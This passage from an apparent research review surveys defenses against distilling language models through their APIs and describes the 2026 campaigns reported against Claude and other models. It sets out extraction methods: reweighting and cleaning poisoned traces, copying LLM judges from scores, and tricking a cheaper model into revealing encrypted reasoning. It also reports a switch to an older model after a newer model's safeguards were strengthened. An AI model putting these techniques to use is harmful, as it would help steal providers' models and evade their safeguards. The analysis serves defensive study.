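| GSM8K | 0.5 billion | 41.2 | 37.7 | 36.5 |
| MATH | 3 billion | 52.6 | 46.6 | 49.4 |
| MATH | 1.5 billion | 34.4 | 29.6 | 31.8 |
| MATH | 0.5 billion | 25.8 | 19.8 | 20.8 |
| MMLU | 3 billion | 61.2 | 59.4 | 59.9 |
| MMLU | 1.5 billion | 55.3 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| MMLU | 0.5 billion | 46.5 | 45.1 | 45.0 |

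In five of the nine rows, the attacker does better without the probabilities than with the defended ones. If the attacker picks the better option in each row, the fall is between 1.3 and 5.0 points. The 12-point fall comes from a method that works poorly against the defense. The same attacker would have reached 58.5% with classical distillation, which works about as well as that method against the undefended model.

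On GSM8K and MATH, the students in the last column learned from worked solutions included in the data sets, not from the target model, so their scores are what an attacker could get without querying the API. When training on defended probabilities leaves a student below that level, as in all three MATH rows, an attacker can avoid the harm by ignoring the probabilities. Only the MMLU rows come from a real text-only attack, in which the students learned from the undefended model's text.

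Fang and colleagues did not train a student model on the defended model's text alone, so we can't tell whether the changes to the text protect the model. If they don't, the defense makes the model somewhat less accurate for customers and protects it no better than withholding the probabilities would. Another limitation, which Libon and colleagues point out, is that the evaluation uses only a naive attacker.

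The theory behind the matrix also has a problem. Fang and colleagues measure leakage by conditional mutual information, which is how much the logits reveal about the input beyond what the correct next token reveals. They prove that multiplying the logits by a fixed matrix can never increase this leakage. However, an invertible matrix doesn't reduce it either, because anyone who knows the matrix can undo it. Their matrix is the identity plus a correction of rank 32, and matrices of this form are nearly always invertible. Their proof allows for this case, but they don't discuss it there. The protection therefore depends on attackers not knowing the matrix. Fang and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to estimate and reverse it, although such attacks defeated MAD in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

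Fang and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the returned logits contain only the label. The leakage is then zero, and distillation becomes ordinary training on labels. An API that returns only text already withholds all other information in the logits.

### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model as a judge, asking it to score another model's answer from 1 to 10. The judge is then in effect a ten-class classifier, and the text it returns is the label. A provider cannot change the label without giving the customer a wrong score.

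Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGESTEALER*, copied judges from such scores without using token probabilities. They chose answers that differed from earlier ones or for which the student's predictions were uncertain, collected the judge's scores, and converted them into comparisons and rankings without further queries. For example, if one answer scored 8 and another 5, the student was also trained to rate the first as better.

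A student with 1.7 billion parameters, trained to copy GPT-5.4 as a judge, matched its exact score on 38% of test answers and came within one point on 59%. When choosing the better of two answers, the student agreed with the judge 77% of the time. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the figures were 54%, 73% and 87%. The DeepSeek figures are high considering that judges aren't always consistent. Across the judges that Sun and colleagues examined, comparisons derived from a judge's scores matched its direct comparisons only 89% of the time.

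Scores also have an order, which partly makes up for the missing probabilities. If the judge gives an answer a 7, 6 and 8 are more plausible alternatives than 1, so the attack moves some of the label's probability to neighboring scores during training. Without this smoothing, the share of the GPT-5.4 student's scores within one point of the judge's fell from 61% to 56% on one data set and from 59% to 58% on the other. The attacker infers this extra information from the meaning of the scale, so hiding or distorting the true probabilities doesn't remove it.

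Repeated sampling is also more practical against a judge than against a chatbot, because a score is a token or two long. Querying the judge 900 times about one answer would give the probability of each of the ten scores with a standard error of at most 0.017. Sun and colleagues instead collected scores for many different answers, which is probably a better use of the queries.

Sun and colleagues note that most language-model APIs return only text, which is hard to perturb without lowering its quality. If an API also returns probabilities, they suggest distorting those as ModelGuard does and leaving the text unchanged. This could not affect their attack, which never uses the probabilities. They report that the attack remained effective against the other defenses they tried, including one designed to hinder distillation by perturbing outputs. They don't compare the attack with a student model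 given the judge's true score probabilities, so the maximum protection for judges is still unknown.

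## Language models whose reasoning is altered or hidden and whose final answer is kept

A student model can learn much more from a model's reasoning trace than from its final answer, so some defenses withhold or alter the trace and keep the answer. These defenses change too much text for the total-variation bound to be useful, but a weaker form of the argument still applies. An attacker can always discard the reasoning and keep the answers, so the protection is at most the difference between what the best attack achieves with the original traces and what the best attack achieves with answers alone.

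This ceiling allows more protection than the one for classifiers, because the answer "408" omits the whole multiplication, while a label omits only a few small probabilities. However, the attacker can also use whatever reasoning customers still receive, and customers can follow that reasoning only if it makes sense. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a researcher who asks for a proof. An attacker collecting training data might send the same request, and leaving out steps would harm both.

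### What a student learns from answers alone

In the simplest answer-only attack, the student learns to give the final answer directly after the question. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, tried this with Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with about 3 billion parameters. They compared it with training on the output of three commercial models, which included summaries of their reasoning. The table shows the student's accuracy on school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH).

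| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Output of Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Output of Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Output of GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Taken at face value, the results imply that withholding all the reasoning would lower the attacker's scores by about 51 points on GSM8K and 5 on MATH, but the GSM8K figure is almost certainly too high. Very low scores can reflect the test conditions as much as the student's ability. For example, Javaheri and colleagues list the same untrained model at 0.8% on GSM8K in one experiment and 21.1% in another. More importantly, a small model that has to answer at once cannot work through the problem, so this attack makes poor use of the answers.

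Reinforcement learning makes better use of the final answers. The student writes many attempts at each question, and training makes the attempts that end in the right answer more likely. The attacker needs to supply only the answers because the student produces its own reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues compared this method with training first on a larger model's full traces and then using reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests.

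| Student | Reinforcement learning alone | Traces, then reinforcement learning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 40.3 | 41.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.6 | 65.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.6 | 73.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 14.7 | 21.5 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.3 | 30.5 | 6.2 |

All five students did better with traces, which is evidence that traces contain something the answers don't. But the last column also estimates the maximum protection, and its values are far below 51 points. The Qwen rows are the least informative because Qwen models can improve under reinforcement learning even when the rewards are spurious.

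The estimate for Llama may be too low. Allouah and colleagues trained the same student on traces alone, with a different target model and different training questions, and it reached 57% on GSM8K. In the experiment above, it reached 48.7% after both stages. The best attack with traces is therefore probably stronger than the one in the table. The reinforcement learning also used answer keys that came with the questions. An attacker without them would have to rely on the target model's answers, some of which are wrong.

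Traces help because reinforcement learning can reward only solutions that the student sometimes finds already. A student that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of solving it in eight attempts during training. If training on traces beforehand raises its success rate to one in 20, that chance becomes 34%. Javaheri and colleagues measured how often a model solved a problem at least once in up to 128 attempts, and training on traces raised this score more than reinforcement learning did. Hiding the reasoning may therefore protect a model better on problems well beyond the student's ability.

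### Antidistillation sampling

The best-known defense of this kind is antidistillation sampling (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, *Antidistillation Sampling*, 2025), which alters the reasoning while the model is writing it. The target model favors words that would make a student worse if it trained on them. As in MAD, the provider uses a stand-in for the attacker's student, here a small language model called the proxy student.

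1. Measure the proxy's loss on a set of reasoning problems and calculate the direction *g* in which a change to its parameters would raise that loss fastest. The provider does this only once.
2. Save a second copy of the proxy with its parameters moved a tiny distance *ε* along *g*, which makes it slightly worse at reasoning.
3. For every possible next token *x*, compare the log-probabilities that the two copies give it:

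$$\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p_{\text{worse}}(x) - \log p_{\text{proxy}}(x)}{\varepsilon} .$$

4. Draw the next token with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{T}\log p_{\text{target}}(x) + \lambda\,\Delta(x)\right),$$

where *T* is the sampling temperature.

The penalty term Δ is positive for a token that is more likely under the worse copy. For very small steps, it is proportional to how much the proxy's loss would rise after one training step on that token. Calculating that rise directly would take a separate gradient for each token in the vocabulary. The comparison in step 3 takes only two runs of the proxy to cover the whole vocabulary.

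The provider sets the strength of the defense with *λ*. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the target model gives the natural next word a probability of 0.90 and an odd alternative 0.10, with Δ at −20 for the natural word and +20 for the odd one. With *λ* = 0.01 the probabilities become 0.86 and 0.14. With *λ* = 0.05 they become 0.55 and 0.45, so the model chooses the odd word almost half the time.

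This also harms the target model. Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter target, with Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. The target could keep about 70% accuracy while the student did worse than if it had never trained on the traces. Doing the same damage to the student by raising the temperature, which makes the output more random, lowered the target's accuracy to 20%. At a milder setting that Allouah and colleagues tested on GSM8K, the target's accuracy fell from 87.2% to 82.1% and a naive student's from 57% to 34%. Each reply took 2.9 times as long to write.

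The defense therefore doesn't always preserve the final answer, and it can badly damage the reasoning. In one example, about the seats on an airplane, the defended model repeated the question and wrote "raid" over and over. The strength setting, *λ*, is also sensitive to the choice of proxy. When Allouah and colleagues switched to a smaller proxy from the same model family without changing *λ*, the target's accuracy fell to 21.4%.

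### Cleaning the traces and asking again

The original evaluation and Jiang's benchmark of defenses both used a naive attacker who asked each question once, though Jiang acknowledged that stronger attackers could do better. Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three models and 5,231 GSM8K questions, at five defense strengths that left the target with at least 70% accuracy.

The researchers first deleted repeated passages from the traces before training, which takes no further queries and no knowledge of the defense. The naive student had scored below an untrained one at the higher strengths, but after the cleaning the student beat the untrained one at all five strengths. The researchers also spent some of their queries on questions the target had got wrong, without increasing the total, but this added little.

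A larger query budget helped much more. Libon and colleagues allowed up to four queries per question on average and asked again when an answer was wrong. At the three mildest strengths, two queries per question brought the student almost level with one trained on undefended output. The attacker needs to know which answers are wrong, which is easy with GSM8K because it comes with an answer key but can be hard elsewhere.

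For a fair comparison, the study allows the attacker as many queries as an honest customer would need, on average, to get a correct answer from the defended model. If the model gets a question right in half of its attempts, that number is two. The number is averaged over all the questions and grows with the strength of the defense. With this many queries, the student came close to its undefended score at the higher strengths as well.

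That last result is approximate because Libon and colleagues interpolated it from the budgets they tested. The matching also assumes that customers notice wrong answers and ask again. A customer who doesn't notice gets worse service but makes no extra queries, so the comparison is better for measuring how much the defense harms the service than for predicting what attackers will spend.

API settings also matter, as they did with token bias. When the attacker could fix the first word of each reply, the student gained about 5 more points, and with larger budgets it almost caught up with the undefended student at every strength.

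### Reweighting the traces

An attacker can also keep every trace and give the useful ones more weight in training. Allouah and colleagues derive this attack from a two-player game. The provider chooses a distribution of replies, $p_{\text{released}}$, that stays within a set distance of the original model's. The attacker then chooses how to weight the replies, which gives an effective training distribution $p_{\text{train}}$ that must stay within a set distance of what the provider released. If *v*(*x*, *y*) is the value of reply *y* to prompt *x* as training data, the outcome is

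$$\min_{p_{\text{released}}}\;\max_{p_{\text{train}}}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,v(x,y)\,] .$$

The provider tries to make the replies worth as little as possible, knowing that the attacker will pick out the best of them. When one player's choice is fixed, the other's best response has a simple form:

$$p_{\text{train}} \propto p_{\text{released}}\; e^{\eta v}, \qquad p_{\text{released}} \propto p_{\text{original}}\; e^{-\lambda v} .$$

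Here *η* and *λ* depend on how far each player may move. The attacker raises the weight of valuable replies by the same kind of factor that the provider uses to suppress them. Antidistillation sampling approximates the provider's side and measures a reply's value by how much a training step on it would help the proxy.

In the experiments, a reply gets a high weight if training on it would reduce the student's loss on a separate set of problems. A clear solution therefore gets a higher weight than a page of repeated words. The attacker makes no further queries.

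| Test | Defense | Target model | Naive student | Reweighted student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% |
| GSM8K | Product of experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% |
| MATH | None | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| MATH | Product of experts | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% |

Against antidistillation sampling, reweighting raised the student's accuracy by 17 and 4.5 points on the two tests, a relative gain of about 50% on each. With reweighting, the defense lowers the student's accuracy on GSM8K by only about 5 points. It also lowers the target's accuracy, which honest customers rely on, by 5 points.

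Allouah and colleagues call the measured leakage a lower bound, since a stronger attacker could also choose prompts or ask again. But the bound assumes that the attacker has a separate set of problems for judging the replies. The naive student doesn't have this set, so some of the gain may come from it.

The researchers also tried removing every trace that contained unexpected characters or the same token more than eight times in a row. This filtering raised the naive student's score by only 2.6 points against antidistillation sampling, which seems to conflict with the success of cleaning in the experiments by Libon and colleagues. Their cleaning probably worked better because it deleted the repeated passages and kept the rest of each trace, so less of the useful reasoning was lost.

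Product-of-experts sampling, the other defense in the table, comes from the same game with a cheaper measure of value. A reply counts as valuable if the target model finds it much more likely than a proxy student does, because it probably reflects something the proxy hasn't learned. The provider then draws each token from a blend of the two models,

$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{target}}(x)^{1-\gamma}\; p_{\text{proxy}}(x)^{\gamma} .$$

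This method needs no gradients, and on GSM8K it slowed generation by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.9. A language model graded how easily a reader could check the traces, and it gave more high scores to this method than to antidistillation sampling. Its grades agreed fairly well with a human rater's on 30 traces. But the GSM8K setting in the table has *γ* = 0.65, which gives the small proxy more influence over each word than the model that customers are paying for has.

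### Rewriting the finished trace

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to rewrite the target model's completed reasoning. Their best version searches automatically for a rewriting instruction. One model proposes instructions, and the search scores each by how much it lowers the accuracy of proxy students trained on the rewritten traces.

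The published results are the strongest of any defense in this group. On GSM8K, the accuracy of a Llama-3.2-3B student fell from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the target's rose from 88.8% to 91.6%. The target improved because the rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes. That model, gpt-oss-120b, is far larger than the 7-billion-parameter target, so a company defending its best model couldn't expect the same benefit.

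Trace rewriting also withstood two adaptive attacks. In one, the attacker ran the traces through a paraphrasing program before training. In the other, the attacker used KPOD, a published training method that gives more weight to the informative steps of a solution. Both attacks produced an even worse student than naive training did. Ma and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing destroys whatever structure remains in the traces.

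The traces may have had very little reasoning left in them. Allouah and colleagues examined the rewritten GSM8K traces that the project had released and found that the median length had dropped from 240 words to 2. About 72% had five words or fewer. Paraphrasing or reweighting a two-word trace cannot recover the solution.

Consistent with this, a student trained on rewritten traces reached 8.6%, not far above the 3.4% that Allouah and colleagues got by training the same kind of student on answers alone. Ma and colleagues required the rewritten traces to keep their meaning, but the search scores instructions only by how much they damage students, so an instruction that deletes the reasoning scores well. On this data set, the defense is close to an API that returns only answers, except that it also requires running a second model.

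An attacker can still use reinforcement learning, grading a model's answers against the target's, and the rewriting makes the target's answers slightly better for this purpose. Ma and colleagues tested their defense mainly against supervised training and left other methods to future work.

### Reinforcement learning after poisoned traces

Javaheri and colleagues argue that a serious attacker would use reinforcement learning anyway, since many developers already use it after training on traces. If so, a test that stops after training on traces measures an unfinished model. They ran antidistillation sampling at strengths that removed 10%, 30% and 86% of the target model's accuracy, trained students on the output, and then continued with reinforcement learning. The table shows average scores on the same three mathematics tests as before.

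| Traces used | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before | Qwen2.5-0.5B, after | Llama-3.2-3B, before | Llama-3.2-3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Undefended | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Target loses 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Target loses 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Target loses 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 | not tested | not tested |

The two weaker settings lowered the Qwen student's score by up to 7 points before reinforcement learning, but had no effect afterwards. At the strongest setting, a 6-point gap remained after reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues interpret the first result as a failure of the defense and attribute the second to a very bad teacher.

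Without any traces, reinforcement learning alone took the Qwen student to 40.3, 0.3 points below the student with undefended traces. The traces added almost nothing for a defense to protect, so the experiment can't show whether reinforcement learning repairs the damage from poisoned traces or makes traces unnecessary for this student. The 6-point gap at the strongest setting isn't real protection either, because an attacker who ended up at 34.3 could discard the traces and reach 40.3.

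The Llama student is a better test, and here the defense worked. With poisoned traces, the student scored 5.6 or 6.5 points lower than with clean traces, even after reinforcement learning, and also lower than with no traces. An attacker who tried training both with and without the poisoned traces would discard them and score 24.3, so in this experiment the defense lowers the attacker's score by at most 3.6 points.

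Returning only answers would have protected the model just as well without the 10% loss of accuracy. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any provider would accept even that loss, and weaker settings of the defense did not noticeably harm the Llama student.

### Summaries in place of traces

A provider can hide the reasoning trace without damaging its answers and show customers a summary instead, as several large companies do. But a summary that shows customers roughly how the model reached its answer may also be enough to train a student model. Javaheri and colleagues first tested this with an open target model, whose full traces they could use for comparison. They had one model summarize the traces and a small, weak model expand the summaries into worked solutions. They trained a Llama-3.2-3B student on these solutions and then with reinforcement learning. In a second round, they repeated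 both stages with harder questions.

| Training | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| Full traces, one round | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |
| Expanded summaries, one round | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
| Full traces, two rounds | 48.4 | 26.1 | 22.4 |
| Expanded summaries, two rounds | 49.0 | 23.5 | 20.6 |

After one round, the student trained on summaries scored about as well as the student trained on full traces on the two harder tests, Minerva Math and MATH500. On GSM8K, it scored 12 points lower than the student trained on full traces, and also lower than a student trained with reinforcement learning alone. A second round closed the GSM8K gap, but the student trained on full traces then led by about 2 points on the harder tests. Summaries may therefore slow an attacker and withhold a little of what the traces contain.

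The gain came from the summaries. When the weak model wrote solutions without seeing them, its text gave the student no advantage after reinforcement learning. Unexpanded summaries improved the student at first, as the commercial models' summaries did for Allouah and colleagues, but the improvement disappeared after reinforcement learning. Testing the student only before reinforcement learning would therefore have overestimated how much it can gain from a summary alone.

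Javaheri and colleagues then used summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They also had full traces from Claude and GPT-5 mini. Students trained on those traces averaged 29.1 and 28.8, respectively, after reinforcement learning, compared with 24.3 for reinforcement learning alone. On the harder tests, students trained from the summaries scored close to those trained on full traces. On GSM8K, students trained from the summaries did better than those trained on full traces for Claude and somewhat worse for GPT-5 mini.

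The attack used each model's visible reply along with its summary, and a reply to a mathematics question often contains a derivation. In one example, GPT-5 mini's reply to a counting problem gave the full calculation and then a second way to reach the same number. Removing the summaries might therefore have changed little, and a provider that also removed the derivation from the reply would give customers only a number.

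### Small students and checkable answers

The students in these experiments had at most about 3 billion parameters, and nearly all the tests were in mathematics. The evidence for larger models is only indirect. Javaheri and colleagues compared published versions of Qwen2.5-32B and found that one trained with reinforcement learning averaged 93.6%, against 91.4% for one trained on the traces of DeepSeek-R1, a strong open reasoning model. A third version, trained with a simpler reinforcement learning setup on easier questions, scored 85.1%. An attacker's success without traces evidently depends on how well the attacker can run reinforcement learning, which also takes a lot of computing power.

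Mathematics suits the answer-only attack unusually well because a program can check the final answer. Tests can likewise show whether the code works in some programming tasks. A legal memo or a research plan has no short answer to check, so an attacker would have to train on the whole visible reply. The experiments don't measure how much more the attacker would gain by also training on the hidden reasoning.

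## Evidence from deployed APIs and reported distillation campaigns

Commercial language-model APIs already use some of the defenses described above. According to Javaheri and colleagues, the GPT, Claude and Gemini APIs return a summary of the model's reasoning and leave the final answer unaltered. Any customer can therefore collect the data for a text-only or answer-only attack through normal use.

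### What the APIs return

Libon and colleagues note that APIs once offered token probabilities widely, but many providers have restricted them because of the risk of extraction. If an API no longer returns any probabilities, a defense that preserves the text has no probabilities to distort.

| Output | What the large providers do | Attack that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Token log-probabilities | Many restrict them | Training on probabilities, where an API still offers them |
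| Full reasoning trace | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold it | Asking the model to write out its steps in the reply |
| Summary of the trace | All three return it | Expanding the summary into a worked solution |
| Generated text | All three return it | Text-only attack |
| Final answer | All three return it | Answer-only attack |

Some APIs also return the model's hidden reasoning, encrypted, alongside the answer. Customers can't read it, but an attacker can send it to a cheaper model from the same family and trick that model into outputting it word for word. Javaheri and colleagues used a version of this attack to get the full reasoning traces of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini for their experiments. Google had already blocked the attack for Gemini.

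Providers have also changed the input settings. Libon and colleagues report that Anthropic removed prefilling, which lets the user write the start of the reply, starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek's API still allows prefilling, which would make a defense like antidistillation sampling easier to defeat.

A leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, exposed two less visible measures, which Libon and colleagues also describe. One summarizes the reasoning the model writes between tool calls. The other silently adds fake tool definitions to the instructions in Anthropic's own command-line sessions. A student model trained on those sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist, though an attacker who noticed could presumably filter out the calls.

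### The reported campaigns

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation attacks in February 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' outputs. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese companies.

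Anthropic has since published larger figures. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) describes a letter the company sent to two US senators in June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The September figures below come from two news accounts of that report, unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

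| Anthropic's statement | Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | not given | over 150,000 | not given |
| February | Moonshot AI | not given | over 3.4 million | hundreds |
| February | MiniMax | not given | over 13 million | not given |
| June | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 |
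| September | Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not given |
| September | Z.ai | June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 |
| September | Xiaomi | March and April | over 400,000 | not given |

The two Alibaba rows overlap in time, so they can't simply be added together.

These budgets are far larger than those in the academic experiments. Libon and colleagues needed at most about 21,000 queries to undo most of the damage from antidistillation sampling. With 151 million exchanges, an attacker could ask almost 38 million questions four times each. A defense that works only when the attacker asks each question once would offer little protection against a campaign of this size.

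However, an exchange isn't necessarily a training example. Anthropic found one proxy network that mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, and US agencies say MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own software development. The counts are therefore better evidence of how much access these companies had than of how much data they trained on.

### Which outputs the campaigns collected

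All the data collection Anthropic describes used text. In one technique it attributes to DeepSeek, prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. According to unwire.hk, operators linked to Alibaba put a fixed instruction in every request to make Claude write its reasoning as ordinary text, and used the results to train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

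Reasoning written on request may differ from the hidden trace and may be less useful for training. But the experiments on expanded summaries suggest that a student doesn't need the original trace if it has worked solutions of similar value. An attacker can still ask for worked solutions when the trace is withheld.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A grade is a single label, like the scores Sun and colleagues used to copy language-model judges, so hiding the reasoning or token probabilities doesn't protect it. The campaigns also used Claude to write many new problems for reinforcement learning, and these have no hidden reasoning to protect.

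The September report describes a harder case for defenders. Moonshot allegedly forwarded requests from customers of its chatbot, Kimi, to Claude, presented Claude's replies as Kimi's, and kept them as training data. It sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days. That averages about 56 requests per account, or fewer than six a day, no more than an ordinary user might send.

The content would also have looked ordinary, because real people wrote the requests. Some of the forwarded traffic even contained working login credentials for an organization linked to Russia's defense ministry. Defenses that single out unusual queries, such as adaptive misinformation and D-ADD, would have very little basis for flagging this traffic.

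SenseTime, another Chinese company, reportedly bought records of Claude conversations from data vendors. A buyer like this never sends a query, so neither query limits nor checks on its accounts would stop it.

### How reliable are the accusations?

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases from reports by other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched the timing of MiniMax's campaign to that company's public product plans. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it competes with these companies and argues that the attacks strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China.

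The US government made similar accusations on September 8, 2026, in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting in late 2024 or earlier.

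The advisory is only partly independent confirmation. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it reports that DeepSeek prompted models to narrate their reasoning and that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Anthropic had published both details in February. SecureWorld also notes that the advisory's claim that the Chinese government was aware of the campaigns is an inference, with no direct evidence given.

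Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the advisory dates R1's release to early 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, but OpenAI publishes that model's weights, so copying it requires no access to OpenAI's API.

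The advisory and Anthropic's September report also differ on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The agencies say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from it to train Kimi-K3. Anthropic lists only one distillation case involving a model of that class, and unwire.hk's account connects Fable with Z.ai. The advisory and the report may both be right, because Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases.

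The Chinese foreign ministry has rejected the advisory. Its spokesperson Mao Ning said the United States was making groundless accusations and stigmatizing China, according to unwire.hk. DeepSeek was earlier accused of copying when it released R1. Javaheri and colleagues cite the company's 2025 paper in *Nature* as a rebuttal of those earlier accusations, but it can't be used to rebut accusations about traffic in 2026.

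These doubts give little reason to think that large-scale collection didn't happen. Three competing American companies reported it separately, and the amounts are plausible for services that sell access to anyone who can open an account. The attribution to particular companies, and especially to their governments, is less certain.

### Account checks and covert changes to answers

Most of the countermeasures Anthropic announced in February target accounts and traffic. The company built classifiers to recognize distillation, including prompts meant to draw out reasoning, and tools to find coordinated accounts. It shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers. It also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and startups, the routes attackers used most often to open fraudulent accounts.

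The federal agencies recommend similar monitoring. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the warning signs, including round-the-clock use without normal pauses, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, and sudden changes in identifying metadata.

Such signs can vary widely. The accounts in Anthropic's June letter averaged about 26 exchanges a day, while the Alibaba accounts in its September report averaged about 470. A volume limit might catch accounts like the later ones, but a limit low enough to catch the earlier ones would also catch many paying customers. Banning accounts also has a limited effect. Anthropic describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one the company banned.

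Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but the campaign had already reached 13 million exchanges. Javaheri and colleagues conclude from the public reports that such monitoring probably detects attacks only in hindsight, and they consider real-time detection across many related queries an important problem for future work.

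The agencies also advise providers to secretly alter their answers to suspected attackers. Some of the suggested changes keep the answer correct and vary only its style or how it is reached, so they can't protect a model better than an answer-only API does. The advisory says that the Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect countermeasures, so the naive attackers in most published evaluations are a poor model of real attackers.

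Another suggestion is to send suspected attackers to a weaker model. This changes the answers, so the ceiling doesn't apply, and an attacker could get a considerably worse student. But this defense depends on the provider identifying the right accounts. SecureWorld notes that an honest customer with heavy traffic could be downgraded by mistake, and that heavy users may now wonder whether they are being downgraded. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes, so providers would have to distinguish these people from attackers too.

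Refusing to answer has reportedly worked at least once. According to unwire.hk, Z.ai first tried to extract Claude Fable's cyberattack skills, then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 after Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards. The defense withheld the answers the attacker wanted, so a text-only attack had nothing to collect. Anthropic could accept the loss to customers because it had safety reasons to refuse those requests anyway, but it could hardly refuse all programming or mathematics questions.

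### The missing measurements

Anthropic says that the rapid progress of the accused companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Neither its February post nor the agencies' advisory supports such claims by comparing a model trained on the collected outputs with the same model trained without them. Only the accused companies could easily run that experiment. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but SecureWorld notes that they offer no independent accounting.

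It is just as hard to tell from the campaigns how well the output defenses worked. The attackers collected huge amounts of text while the providers were hiding reasoning traces, so hiding the traces didn't deter them, but it may have made the resulting student models worse. To find out, a provider would have to train comparable students on full traces, on the outputs customers receive, and on final answers alone.

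Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes an evaluation of distillation, but Javaheri and colleagues say it measures the student before any reinforcement learning. Their own experiments with poisoned traces and unexpanded summaries showed that such a test can mislead in either direction.
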